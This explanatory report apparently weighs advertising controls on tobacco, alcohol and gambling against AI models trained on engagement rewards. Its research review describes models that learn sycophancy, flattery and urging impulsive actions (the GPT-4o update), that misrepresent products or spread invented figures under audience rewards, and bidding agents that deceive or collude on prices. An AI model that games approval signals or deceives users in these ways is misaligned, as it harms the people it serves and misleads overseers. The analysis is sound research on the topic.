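# What tobacco, alcohol and gambling advertising controls can teach about AI content optimised for engagement

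## What advertising controls do and what an engagement reward is

Advertising controls are rules that limit how companies promote products that remain legal to buy. Governments have applied them to tobacco, alcohol and gambling for decades, reasoning that promotion leads some people to smoke, drink or bet more. Some controls are laws, and others are industry codes or the policies of a single publisher.

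Artificial intelligence is a new source of the same kind of encouragement. Developers can train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write whatever gets the most clicks, thumbs-up or minutes of attention. A training signal based on such measures is called an engagement reward. A model trained on one may learn to encourage heavy drinking or risky betting if audiences respond well to it, even though no brewer or bookmaker asked for that. Whether advertising rules can help depends on what they control and how the training works.

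### What the existing rules act on

Many controls ban advertising from a medium, either entirely or at certain hours. Ireland bans alcohol advertisements on television between 3am and 9pm, and on weekday radio from 3pm until 10am the next day. The health minister, Stephen Donnelly, announced the rule in gov.ie's *Minister for Health commences broadcast watershed for alcohol advertisements*, and it took effect on 10 January 2025. The rule is meant to protect children, but it does so only roughly, because some children watch television after 9pm.

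A rule can also depend on who is in the audience. The British code for non-broadcast advertising, written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), bans alcohol advertisements from any medium where under-18s make up 25% or more of the audience. Because the threshold is a share, a very popular site can stay under it and still reach many children. For example, an audience of ten million that is 20% under-18s includes two million children.

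Other rules restrict an advertisement's content rather than its placement. Under CAP's rule 18.17, an alcohol advertisement may give facts about what is in the drink but may not make claims about health, fitness or weight control. A list of forbidden claims leaves everything else permitted. France's 1991 law on alcohol and tobacco advertising, the Loi Évin, instead sets out what advertisers can or must do, an approach that Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) describes as novel. Section 13 of Ireland's alcohol act would similarly confine advertisements to factual information, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory it had not yet come into force when the minister announced the broadcasting rule.

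Direct marketing, which sends offers to known customers by email, text message or app notification, has its own rules. The Gambling Commission's *Direct marketing preferences*, a licence condition, requires British online gambling firms to ask customers for consent separately for each product (betting, casino, bingo) and each channel (phone, email, text), with every option set to "no" until the customer changes it.

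Warnings add information to a promotion without removing any of it. For example, United States law has required a health warning on cigarette packets since 1966. The strictest control is a full ban, which covers all advertising, promotion and sponsorship of a product. Britain's Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 comes close, with narrow exceptions. Most of the other rules above are partial restrictions, because they ban promotion only in certain media, at certain times, in certain formats or to certain audiences.

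All of these rules depend on someone being able to identify the advertisement. The Irish rule needs a broadcasting schedule, the 25% rule needs audience figures, a content rule needs a fixed text that a reviewer can read, and a consent rule needs a list of customers. AI output sometimes comes with none of these.

### How a model learns from an audience

A language model generates text one piece at a time, selecting each according to a set of probabilities. Training changes these probabilities. With an engagement reward, training raises or lowers them depending on how the audience responds.

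El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a small version of the process in which every step is visible. They gave a language model a news article and had it write two social media posts about it. Twenty simulated readers, each another language model playing a person with a particular biography, wrote down some thoughts on the two posts and picked one. El and Zou kept the post that the majority preferred, discarded the other, and adjusted the model to make it more likely to write the winning post when given that article. They did this with 1,024 articles.

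Let *a* be the article, *m* the winning post, and π(*m* | *a*) the probability that the model writes *m* when given *a*. Training minimises the average of −log π(*m* | *a*), which is smaller when the model is more likely to write the winning post. The formula includes neither the post's accuracy nor what happens to the reader afterwards. El and Zou told their models in the prompt to stay truthful, but the reward did not depend on whether the models did.

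A company cannot show every draft to real people and wait for the clicks, so companies usually add a step. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a model to write advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook had often run several wordings with the same image and the same targeting, so the team could see which wording had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that end in a click. From these pairs they trained a second model, a reward model, which gives any text a score *r*. The standard formula ties the scores to the chance that text A beats text B:

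P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The ad-writing model then produced new texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more likely. Meta also subtracted points for drifting too far from the original model and for length, because the model tended to write overly long advertisements. So developers can penalise unwanted traits that the reward encourages, provided they have noticed them and can measure them.

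Chatbots can learn in much the same way from other kinds of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the declared goal of raising engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also experimented with signals from users, including whether they wrote back within ten minutes and whether they gave a reply a thumbs-up or a "love" emoji.

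### Why the score is only a stand-in

The model learns from a score, and there are several gaps between that score and anything good for the user.

The narrowest gap is between the reward model's score and real engagement. The reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on user traffic rated the replies of their twelfth version better 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually reached 50 to 65%. With real users, engagement depth (how much active users used the product) fell 2.9%. The chat model had learned to score higher without engaging people more. The gap between engagement and what the business wants is wider. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

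Companies have every reason to find these gaps, because the gaps lose them money. They have less reason to find the gap between engagement and the user's own good, since the loop can run without anyone measuring it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons to expect this gap. People tend to reward answers that support what they already think. They rate a reply now, while its harm may show up much later. They also cannot see everything the model did, so a customer may well give a good rating to an assistant that falsely reports a successful booking. Someone trying to quit smoking who asks whether one cigarette would really matter may be happy that evening to hear that it wouldn't.

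*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve long-term wellbeing, attributes part of the problem to how developers collect their data. People's judgments of which of two replies is better within a single session are cheap to collect and easy to train on, but developers rarely measure outcomes over months.

Meta may have the best evidence that user signals mislead, because it was trying to raise engagement and had no obvious motive to find fault with those signals. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. A scorer trained on thumbs-up therefore rated wordy answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when saying thank you or good night, so the scorer learned to give flattery high scores. The team concluded that these signals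 were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help pick out good examples.

Rewarding time spent is no safer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined which kinds of message came before long continuations, in logs that included some extremely heavy users. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already inclined to talk for hours may be more likely to get into romance with a chatbot. But a reward for length would favour such messages either way.

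Audience response still has some value. As OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But training strongly reinforces whatever the score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

### Three routes to the user

The most familiar way for an AI product to promote something harmful is a paid advertisement beside an answer. ChatGPT shows advertisements on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI labels them, sells them as placements and runs them on systems separate from the chat model. Its *Ad policies* currently exclude alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

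Unlike an advertisement, a generated post tuned to win an audience can promote drinking without anyone paying for the promotion. If posts that encourage binge drinking get more readers, training favours those posts, even though whoever runs the account may not have wanted that in particular. Tuning for engagement can overlap with ordinary advertising. Meta's ad-writing model learned from clicks, but an advertiser chooses the text and Facebook runs it as an advertisement, so the usual advertising rules can still apply.

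Another route is conversational advice tuned to please the person asking. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small trial before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes acting together, with the new reward probably contributing, so the episode is not a clean test of engagement rewards. It does show that a real product can deliver harmful encouragement as help, in answer to the user's own question.

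Somebody pays for an advertisement, the audience can usually recognise it, and it is separate from the product that carries it. The main difference with generated content is that it may have none of these features. Suppose a chatbot tells a wavering user to place a bet. No bookmaker paid for the sentence, so a regulator has no contract or invoice to trace. Nothing marks it as promotion, and the user probably takes it for advice. The sentence is also part of the product. A broadcaster can drop a beer commercial without changing the programme, but a developer who wants to remove that sentence has to change or filter what the model writes.

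The older rules fit such a conversation badly. It has no broadcast slot, so a watershed can't apply, and nobody approved its wording in advance. With an audience of one, the share of under-18s is either 0% or 100%, so CAP's audience rule depends on that one user's age. Unpaid promotion existed before AI. For example, a film director may have the hero smoke because it looks good. An engagement reward adds a process that tries out many versions and keeps whichever the audience likes best.

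### Percentage points, relative change and odds

Research on advertising and on AI reports results in several ways that sound alike but can differ a good deal. Suppose 20 of every 100 adults in a town drink heavily, and a year later 30 do. That is a rise of 10 percentage points (30% minus 20%) and a relative rise of 50%, because 10 is half of 20.

Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. In the town, the odds of heavy drinking rose from 20/80, or 0.25, to 30/70, or about 0.43. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. The number of heavy drinkers rose by 50%, so an odds ratio of 1.7 does not mean "70% more heavy drinkers".

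For rare behaviour, the odds ratio is close to the relative change, and the starting level matters most for interpreting either. Jiang and colleagues compared Meta's click-trained model with one trained only to imitate good advertisements, in a trial with 34,849 advertisers. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or roughly two extra clicks per thousand views. Similarly, El and Zou report 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour from one of their models, where the share of posts rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, or 0.26 percentage points. That is 26 more posts in every 10,000, which hardly matters for a single account but would be 260,000 more on a platform carrying a hundred million such posts.

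## Checking whether an engagement reward makes a model promote harm

Before restricting anything, a regulator needs to know whether engagement rewards make models promote harmful behaviour. The most direct test is to take a model, train a copy of it on audience response, and count the harmful outputs from both. El and Zou did this with simulated readers. Companies have run much larger tests on real users and published a good deal about engagement, but very little about harm.

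### How the experiment worked

El and Zou used two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are small compared with the models behind commercial chatbots. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, sales pitches for electronics and campaign speeches for congressional candidates. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

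GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the twenty readers. Their biographies came from a collection of characters written for dialogue research. Some of the readers are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two ways of training. One is the method described earlier, in which the model learns to imitate the winning text. The other, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each reader thought of the two texts. Let *t*ᵢ be the thoughts that reader *i* wrote about posts *m*₁ and *m*₂. Text feedback then minimises the average of

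−log π(*m* | *a*) − Σᵢ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

The first term is the same as in imitation training, and the sum runs over all twenty readers. The method uses comments because they may show why a post won, while a vote shows only which post won. Text feedback worked a little better than imitation alone for Qwen, whose posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests after text feedback and 55.4% after imitation alone.

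El and Zou measured harm by asking GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, a yes-or-no question about each text. For social media, they asked whether the post encouraged or glamorised unsafe, harmful or illegal actions, and gave violence, trespassing, dangerous stunts and law-breaking as examples. The examples don't include smoking, heavy drinking or betting, which are legal for adults in most places. GPT-4o might well flag a post that encourages binge drinking, but the study doesn't give a separate rate for such posts.

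El and Zou prompted every model, trained or not, to write posts that would get the most likes. The comparison therefore measures what training adds when a model is already prompted for engagement.

### Small counts behind the percentages

The 16.3% rise in unsafe encouragement mentioned earlier is for Qwen after training with text feedback. In a test of 1,024 posts, it means an increase from about 16 flagged posts before training to about 19 after.

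A rise of three posts is small. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and the rates work out at 15, 20 and 14 unsafe posts for the untrained model and 20, 19 and 18 for the trained one. One run on the untrained model therefore matched the highest count for the trained model. The result also depends on which articles happen to be in the test. If each post is an independent draw, chance alone typically moves the difference between two counts of this size by about six posts, twice the rise that El and Zou found.

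Unsafe encouragement rose for both models under both training methods. Llama's rate went from 0.98% (10 posts) to 1.37% (14 posts) after text feedback. The four increases together are stronger evidence than any one alone, though all four comparisons used the same twenty readers and the same judge.

The study's most striking result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, again for Qwen after text feedback. The rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 posts to 49, which is too large a change to attribute to a few unlucky articles. But the judge checked only whether the post contained a number that the article did not. One post from the trained model, about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. That error matters in a news report, but the judge would also have counted a correct figure from another source as disinformation.

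With the same readers, Llama's disinformation instead fell from 7.78% of posts to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57, even though the trained model won more contests than the untrained one. An engagement reward evidently doesn't push every model in the same direction.

The abstract of El and Zou's study also needs careful reading because it pairs results from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in election disinformation comes from Qwen, whose own vote share gain with that training method was 2.4 points.

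### A different audience, a different answer

El and Zou repeated everything with readers who had no biographies, only an age, sex, education, income and an urban or rural home. The trained models still won more contests, but unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7% on average. The table gives the share of social media posts that the judge flagged as encouraging unsafe behaviour.

| Model | Training | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographics only |
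|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 1.60% | 1.73% |
| Qwen | Imitating winners | 1.69% | 1.50% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 1.86% | 1.66% |
| Llama | None | 0.98% | 1.30% |
| Llama | Imitating winners | 1.24% | 1.20% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 1.37% | 1.33% |

El and Zou suggest that unsafe encouragement may appeal to people with particular worldviews and life experiences, which biographies describe but demographic profiles don't. This is plausible, and it would mean that a model's behaviour depends on whose approval it was trained to win.

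The rows for untrained models suggest a more mundane explanation. An untrained model has not learned from either audience, so its two figures should match, apart from chance and any difference in how El and Zou produced the test posts. Llama's figures differ by 0.32 percentage points, more than the 0.26-point rise behind the headline 16.3% increase. The disinformation results have the same problem. After text feedback, Qwen's rate was 4.79% with both audiences, but this was a rise of 188.6% with one and 77.4% with the other, only because the untrained model scored 1.66% in the first case and 2.70% in the second.

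Two findings did hold with both audiences, for both models and both training methods. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 29.1% on average with the biographical readers and by 18.0% with the demographic ones. Populist language in campaign speeches rose by 9.8% and 19.3% respectively.

The populism result is the more reliable of the two because populist language was already common. Qwen's rate rose from 26.7% to 30.0% after imitation training, or about 34 more speeches in 1,024. However, the judge checked for phrases like "take back" and "the system is broken", which are a matter of style and which many human politicians use.

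Misrepresentation is closer to what advertising regulators already police. El and Zou based the judge's question on the United States ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone and nobody had told the model to invent a material. The counts are small here too, and the number of Qwen's pitches with misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 after imitation training.

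Five kinds of harm, two models and two training methods give 20 comparisons per audience. The rate rose in 18 of them with the biographical readers and in 13 with the demographic readers. If training had no effect, about 10 would rise by chance, so the overall tendency is probably real. It is weakest for encouragement of dangerous behaviour, the harm that matters most here.

### What the human checks covered

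El and Zou checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human labels on 20 texts for each kind of harm. For unsafe encouragement, it flagged 6 of the 10 posts that people labelled unsafe and none of the 10 that they labelled safe. If it misses 40% of unsafe posts in general, the true rates for Qwen would be about 2.7% before training and 3.1% after. Ten posts are far too few to rely on that correction, but the reported rates are more likely too low than too high.

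Missed posts would distort the comparison if the share the judge missed changed with training, which it might. El and Zou attribute the misses to indirect or apparently supportive language that encourages something risky. An audience might well like such language, and if a model learned to use more of it, the judge would rate the model as safer than it was. The same subtlety would be a problem in a chatbot, where a reply such as "you've earned a drink tonight" encourages drinking but sounds kind.

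El and Zou also compared the simulated audience's tastes with real people's, but only for sales pitches. They paid 40 participants to compare pitches for 49 products and dropped two who failed attention checks. The rest chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted real shoppers rather well. This doesn't show that real readers prefer posts that encourage harm. El and Zou point out that real users know things about the world and can punish made-up claims.

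Another gap is that the study compares trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen posts. Almost any extra training changes how a model writes, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the readers' preferences.

### The search for a replication

No independent team appears to have published a replication, although each of El and Zou's training runs took only one or two hours on a single high-end graphics processor. They also tried a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but report only how often it won, not how often it wrote something harmful. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

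The closest research is on AI agents that compete for business. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) lists El and Zou's result alongside two such experiments. In one, agents bid for contracts, rewrote their own instructions after each attempt, and over time won more contracts by misrepresenting what they could do. In the other, two agents colluded on prices with help from a model that gave both strategic advice.

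These experiments make it more plausible that competition encourages dishonesty, but the agents changed their instructions, not their training, and none of them was writing for the public. *Evolving Deception* (2026), which also studies bidding agents, found a deception rate above 84% in single-round bidding before the agents had evolved, so competition can't explain all of that deception.

### The GPT-4o update

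The best-documented failure in a real product is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving and had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Besides the new reward for user ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. So a new reward can do damage by weakening an existing one, even if it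 looks harmless when a company tests it alone.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault. The model did well on the standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, but here the model was encouraging ordinary people. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it.

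That trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. It was unlikely to reveal this problem because OpenAI judged the versions partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the new model to get. Flattering users raises those ratings and so improves a model's results on the test.

Retention seems to have played a part as well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made several candidate versions of the update. Four employees said that users of one version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate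 the user, but OpenAI gave the metrics more weight and chose HH.

The sycophancy didn't vanish when OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o trained with a thumbs-up reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a March version that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o had been trained on other audience rewards too. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. The rollback therefore replaced one model trained on audience responses with another.

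The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they can't show how much of the harm came from the reward. Reporters collected them one by one from a service with hundreds of millions of users, and there is no comparable figure for a version trained without user feedback. OpenAI's post-mortem gives no count of harmful replies before or after the update.

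Other kinds of training can also produce a model that gives in to its users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 downloadable models at different stages of training. They looked at whether a model dropped its stated answer when the user objected. This behaviour was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had gone through the later stages. Those stages include imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences, so a rule against thumbs-up rewards might leave much sycophancy in place.

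### Other tests on real users

Meta's controlled experiment gives cleaner evidence than OpenAI's accident. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much they were rewarded for "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

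Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Users rarely give hearts, so a 28% rise is an increase from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 128. In Meta's offline tests, the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions.

Han and colleagues explain that safety suffers because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is the right thing to do, so the model that predicted hearts gave refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such examples out of its data and saw only marginal improvement. Rewarding audience approval can therefore lead directly to harmful promotion. If someone with a gambling problem asks for help choosing a bet, the reply with a tip will probably get the heart. However, the safety result is a score from another model, not a count of harmful replies that users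 received.

The type of reward matters too. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the ordinary version and 2.8% from the aggressive one, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for time spent would presumably have had the opposite effect. Because different engagement signals can change a model's behaviour in different ways, a regulator has to ask which one the company used.

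Evidence from Meta's chat characters covers a longer period but is less informative about harm. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, with depth of use rising by up to 19.4%. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The fall in preachy replies is mostly good, although some of what annotators find preachy may be sensible caution. Meta blocked unsafe prompts and replies with automatic filters, and each model had to pass a safety review before release. The team tracked emojis, bulleted lists and unnecessary refusals from version to version, but published no comparable rate for replies that encouraged harmful behaviour.

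A company can select for engagement without training a model on it. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* describes how Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. As part of the same push for popularity, the company released sexualised companions and loosened its restrictions on sexual material. People made those decisions, and the article doesn't establish that Grok's training rewarded time spent. The decisions could affect users in much the same way as training on engagement, but a rule that covered only training signals wouldn't apply to them.

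Companies can reasonably watch retention, since people abandon tools that don't work, but people may also return for flattery. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that users returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", which is often true. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on two experiments in which people who dealt with a sycophantic AI became less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, and were more likely to say they would use the model again. The experiments measured stated intentions rather than actual visits, but they suggest that retention can't distinguish a helpful model from a flattering one.

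### What a regulator may conclude

A regulator can reasonably accept that an engagement reward can make a model promote harm. When Meta changed a single weight in its training, the safety score fell. OpenAI had reason to prefer another explanation, but concluded that user ratings had probably contributed to a model that urged impulsive actions.

The 16.3% figure shouldn't be used in an impact assessment to estimate how much engagement rewards increase harmful promotion. It comes from about three extra posts, it concerns stunts and law-breaking more than drinking or betting, and the average effect changed sign when El and Zou changed the audience. It could be too high or too low for any particular product. Training aimed at vulnerable users, for example, might give much worse results.

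So useful evidence would have to come from the product and from people like its users. Companies already have most of what they need to produce it. Meta typically gives a new version of its chat characters to 10% of users and the current version to another 10%, then compares engagement after a week. The same test could compare versions with and without the engagement reward and count how often each one encourages smoking, heavy drinking or betting. An independent judge would need to do the counting, and because the behaviour is rare, the test would need far more than 1,024 replies.

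## Estimating how far exposure changes behaviour

A model that encourages betting does harm only if some people bet more as a result. Advertising regulators have long faced the same question of whether exposure changes behaviour. Exposure is the amount of promotion a person encounters, counted in messages, minutes or conversations.

People who see more gambling advertisements tend to gamble more, but either could cause the other. Bookmakers may send more offers to customers who already bet heavily, and someone who is losing money may go looking for a free bet. A third factor, such as impulsiveness, can also cause both. An impulsive person may open several betting accounts, get messages from all of them, and bet a lot for reasons unrelated to the messages.

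Surveys taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a large survey of British sports bettors. Those at higher risk of gambling harm were much more likely to report that marketing prompted unplanned spending. Marketing may affect these people more, or they may get more of it. Hing, Browne and colleagues (2025), in *The high cost of direct marketing from wagering operators, tipsters and affiliates*, followed frequent Australian bettors for two weeks and found that betting and harm rose with each message people received. We would expect this if messages cause betting, but also if bookmakers message their best customers most.

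### Following young people before they start

Randomly assigning children to years of cigarette advertising would be unethical, so tobacco researchers surveyed young people who didn't smoke, asked them about tobacco promotion, and followed up months or years later to see who had started smoking. Since the exposure to promotion came first, smoking can't have caused it.

Lovato, Watts and Stead gathered 19 such studies in *Impact of tobacco advertising and promotion on increasing adolescent smoking behaviours* (2011), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The studies followed more than 29,000 young non-smokers. In 18 of them, those who were more aware of tobacco promotion, or more receptive to it, were more likely to later try cigarettes or become smokers.

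The evidence on alcohol is similar. *Alcohol marketing and youth alcohol consumption* (Jernigan, Noel and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 12 studies covering more than 35,000 young people. All 12 found that greater exposure to marketing was associated with more drinking. The odds ratios for later binge or hazardous drinking ranged from 1.38 to 2.15.

Showing that exposure came before smoking doesn't rule out a common cause. Having friends who smoke may lead a 13-year-old both to notice cigarette advertisements and to start smoking later. Researchers can adjust for friends' smoking if they asked about it, but not for causes they didn't measure. Classing teenagers as "receptive" is also a problem, because those who have a favourite cigarette advertisement may already be interested in smoking. The results are consistent enough that it's hard to believe promotion has no effect, but the size of the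 effect is much less certain.

### One World Cup on two channels

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes people's exposure without their choosing it. McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, used the 2022 football World Cup as one. In Britain, ITV, which sells advertising, including to bookmakers, shared the matches with the BBC, which carries none. A fan who wanted to see a particular match had to watch whichever channel showed it.

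McGrane and colleagues recruited men in England aged 18 to 45 who bet on football, and chose the 400 who bet most often. Every morning during the group stage, which had 48 matches over 13 days, the researchers surveyed the men about the previous day and asked them to copy the details of their bets from their betting accounts. The main analysis covers the 365 men who completed every survey. They typically averaged 10 bets and £78 a week.

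The analysis compares each man with himself. In slightly simplified form, the model is

log(expected bets by man *i* around match *m*) = αᵢ + β × ITVₘ + γ × *x*ᵢₘ

Here ITVₘ is 1 if ITV showed the match and 0 if the BBC did, and *x*ᵢₘ stands for other things that might matter, such as whether England were playing. The fixed effect, αᵢ, takes a separate value for each man and absorbs everything about him that stayed the same over the fortnight, including his income, impulsiveness and number of accounts. The quantity e^β is the ratio of his betting around ITV matches to his betting around BBC matches. A man who averages 2 bets on BBC matches and 2.4 on ITV matches has a ratio of 1.2, and so does a man who averages 0.5 and 0.6.

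The analysis excludes men who never bet around any match, because they have no ratio. The main results use 16,656 pairs of a man and a match, which works out at 347 men and 48 matches.

Betting was 16% to 24% more frequent around ITV matches, depending on how many minutes before and after the match the researchers included.

| Minutes included either side of the match | Number of bets, ITV relative to BBC | Odds of betting at all, ITV relative to BBC | Change in the chance of betting at all |
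|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 3.4 points |
| 15 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 6.7 points |

McGrane and colleagues also describe the men as 22% to 33% more likely to bet during ITV matches, but those figures are increases in the odds of betting. The probability of betting rose by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

In the last column, the effect in the 60-minute window is only a third of the effect in the 10-minute window. This is odd because the longer window contains the shorter one, so a man who bets just before kick-off only because of an advertisement counts in every row. Perhaps many of these men would have bet within the hour anyway, and the advertisements led them to bet closer to the match or to bet again. If so, the 60-minute row is the best guide to how often advertising led a man to bet when he otherwise wouldn't have.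 That row shows about two more bettors for every hundred times a man could have bet on a match, and the confidence interval just includes zero. The percentage points are also rougher than the odds ratios, because converting from odds requires assumptions about each man's usual level of betting.

Fixed effects remove differences between men, but not differences between matches. McGrane and colleagues argue that the broadcasters' division of the matches was as good as random, and the two sets look alike. Matches averaged 101.7 minutes on ITV and 101.1 on the BBC, and the gap between the teams' world rankings averaged 20.7 places on ITV and 21.2 on the BBC. The BBC showed two England matches and ITV showed one, which if anything should have raised betting around BBC matches.

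Even so, there were only 48 matches, and a dramatic one can lead hundreds of men to bet at once. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow unless they allow for this. The channels also differ in ways other than bookmakers' advertisements. Any advertisement break gives viewers a few idle minutes in which they could bet on their phones.

### Extra bets or the same bets elsewhere

Bookmakers often defend marketing as competition for customers. They argue that an advertisement persuades someone who was already going to bet to choose one firm over another. If so, total betting would stay the same, and restricting advertisements would do little for public health.

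McGrane and colleagues counted football bets placed with any bookmaker, and their participants held six accounts on average. The total was higher around ITV matches than around BBC matches. Switching between bookmakers can't explain this difference, because it would have left the total unchanged.

But the men might have switched in other ways. A man may have saved his money on an evening when the BBC showed the match and bet it the next day, when ITV did. He may have bet on football instead of horse racing, which 60% of the sample also bet on. The study measured the number of bets rather than the amount staked, so he may also have split the same stake into smaller bets. The study is good evidence that the men placed more football bets around the advertised matches, but weaker evidence that they gambled more over the month.

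Lead author Ellen McGrane went further in the University of Sheffield's *Research raises concerns over gambling advertising ahead of 2026 World Cup*, suggesting that the advertisements may encourage betting "even among people who had no prior intention to gamble". The study provides little evidence about such people, because its sample consisted of frequent bettors, 59% of whom already had a bet on the tournament.

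The industry doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to McGrane's result, but it did reply to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026), which recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that the head of the Betting and Gaming Council, the bookmakers' trade body, called the committee's work "deeply misguided". Critics objected that the committee had relied on a disputed survey, had judged the industry's own advertising limits before they took effect, and had dismissed fears about the black market based on interviews with state monopolies.

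None of these objections concerns the comparison between ITV and the BBC. The black market objection is serious, but it is about where bettors would go after a ban, and comparing two channels during one tournament can't settle that. The committee argued that there is "no evidence for the safety of gambling advertising". This moves the burden of proof to the industry, but a lack of proof that the advertising is safe doesn't show how much harm it does.

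### The Australian opt-out trial

A randomised trial assigns promotions by chance, so bettors' existing habits don't affect who receives them. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues ran such a trial of direct marketing in Australia in 2023 (*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, 2026). They recruited people who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and said they were willing to stop receiving offers. A computer assigned each person to one of two groups. One group had to opt out of marketing from every bookmaker they used and send proof, such as a screenshot. The other carried on as usual. Over 14 days, both groups answered seven surveys about their betting in the previous 48 hours.

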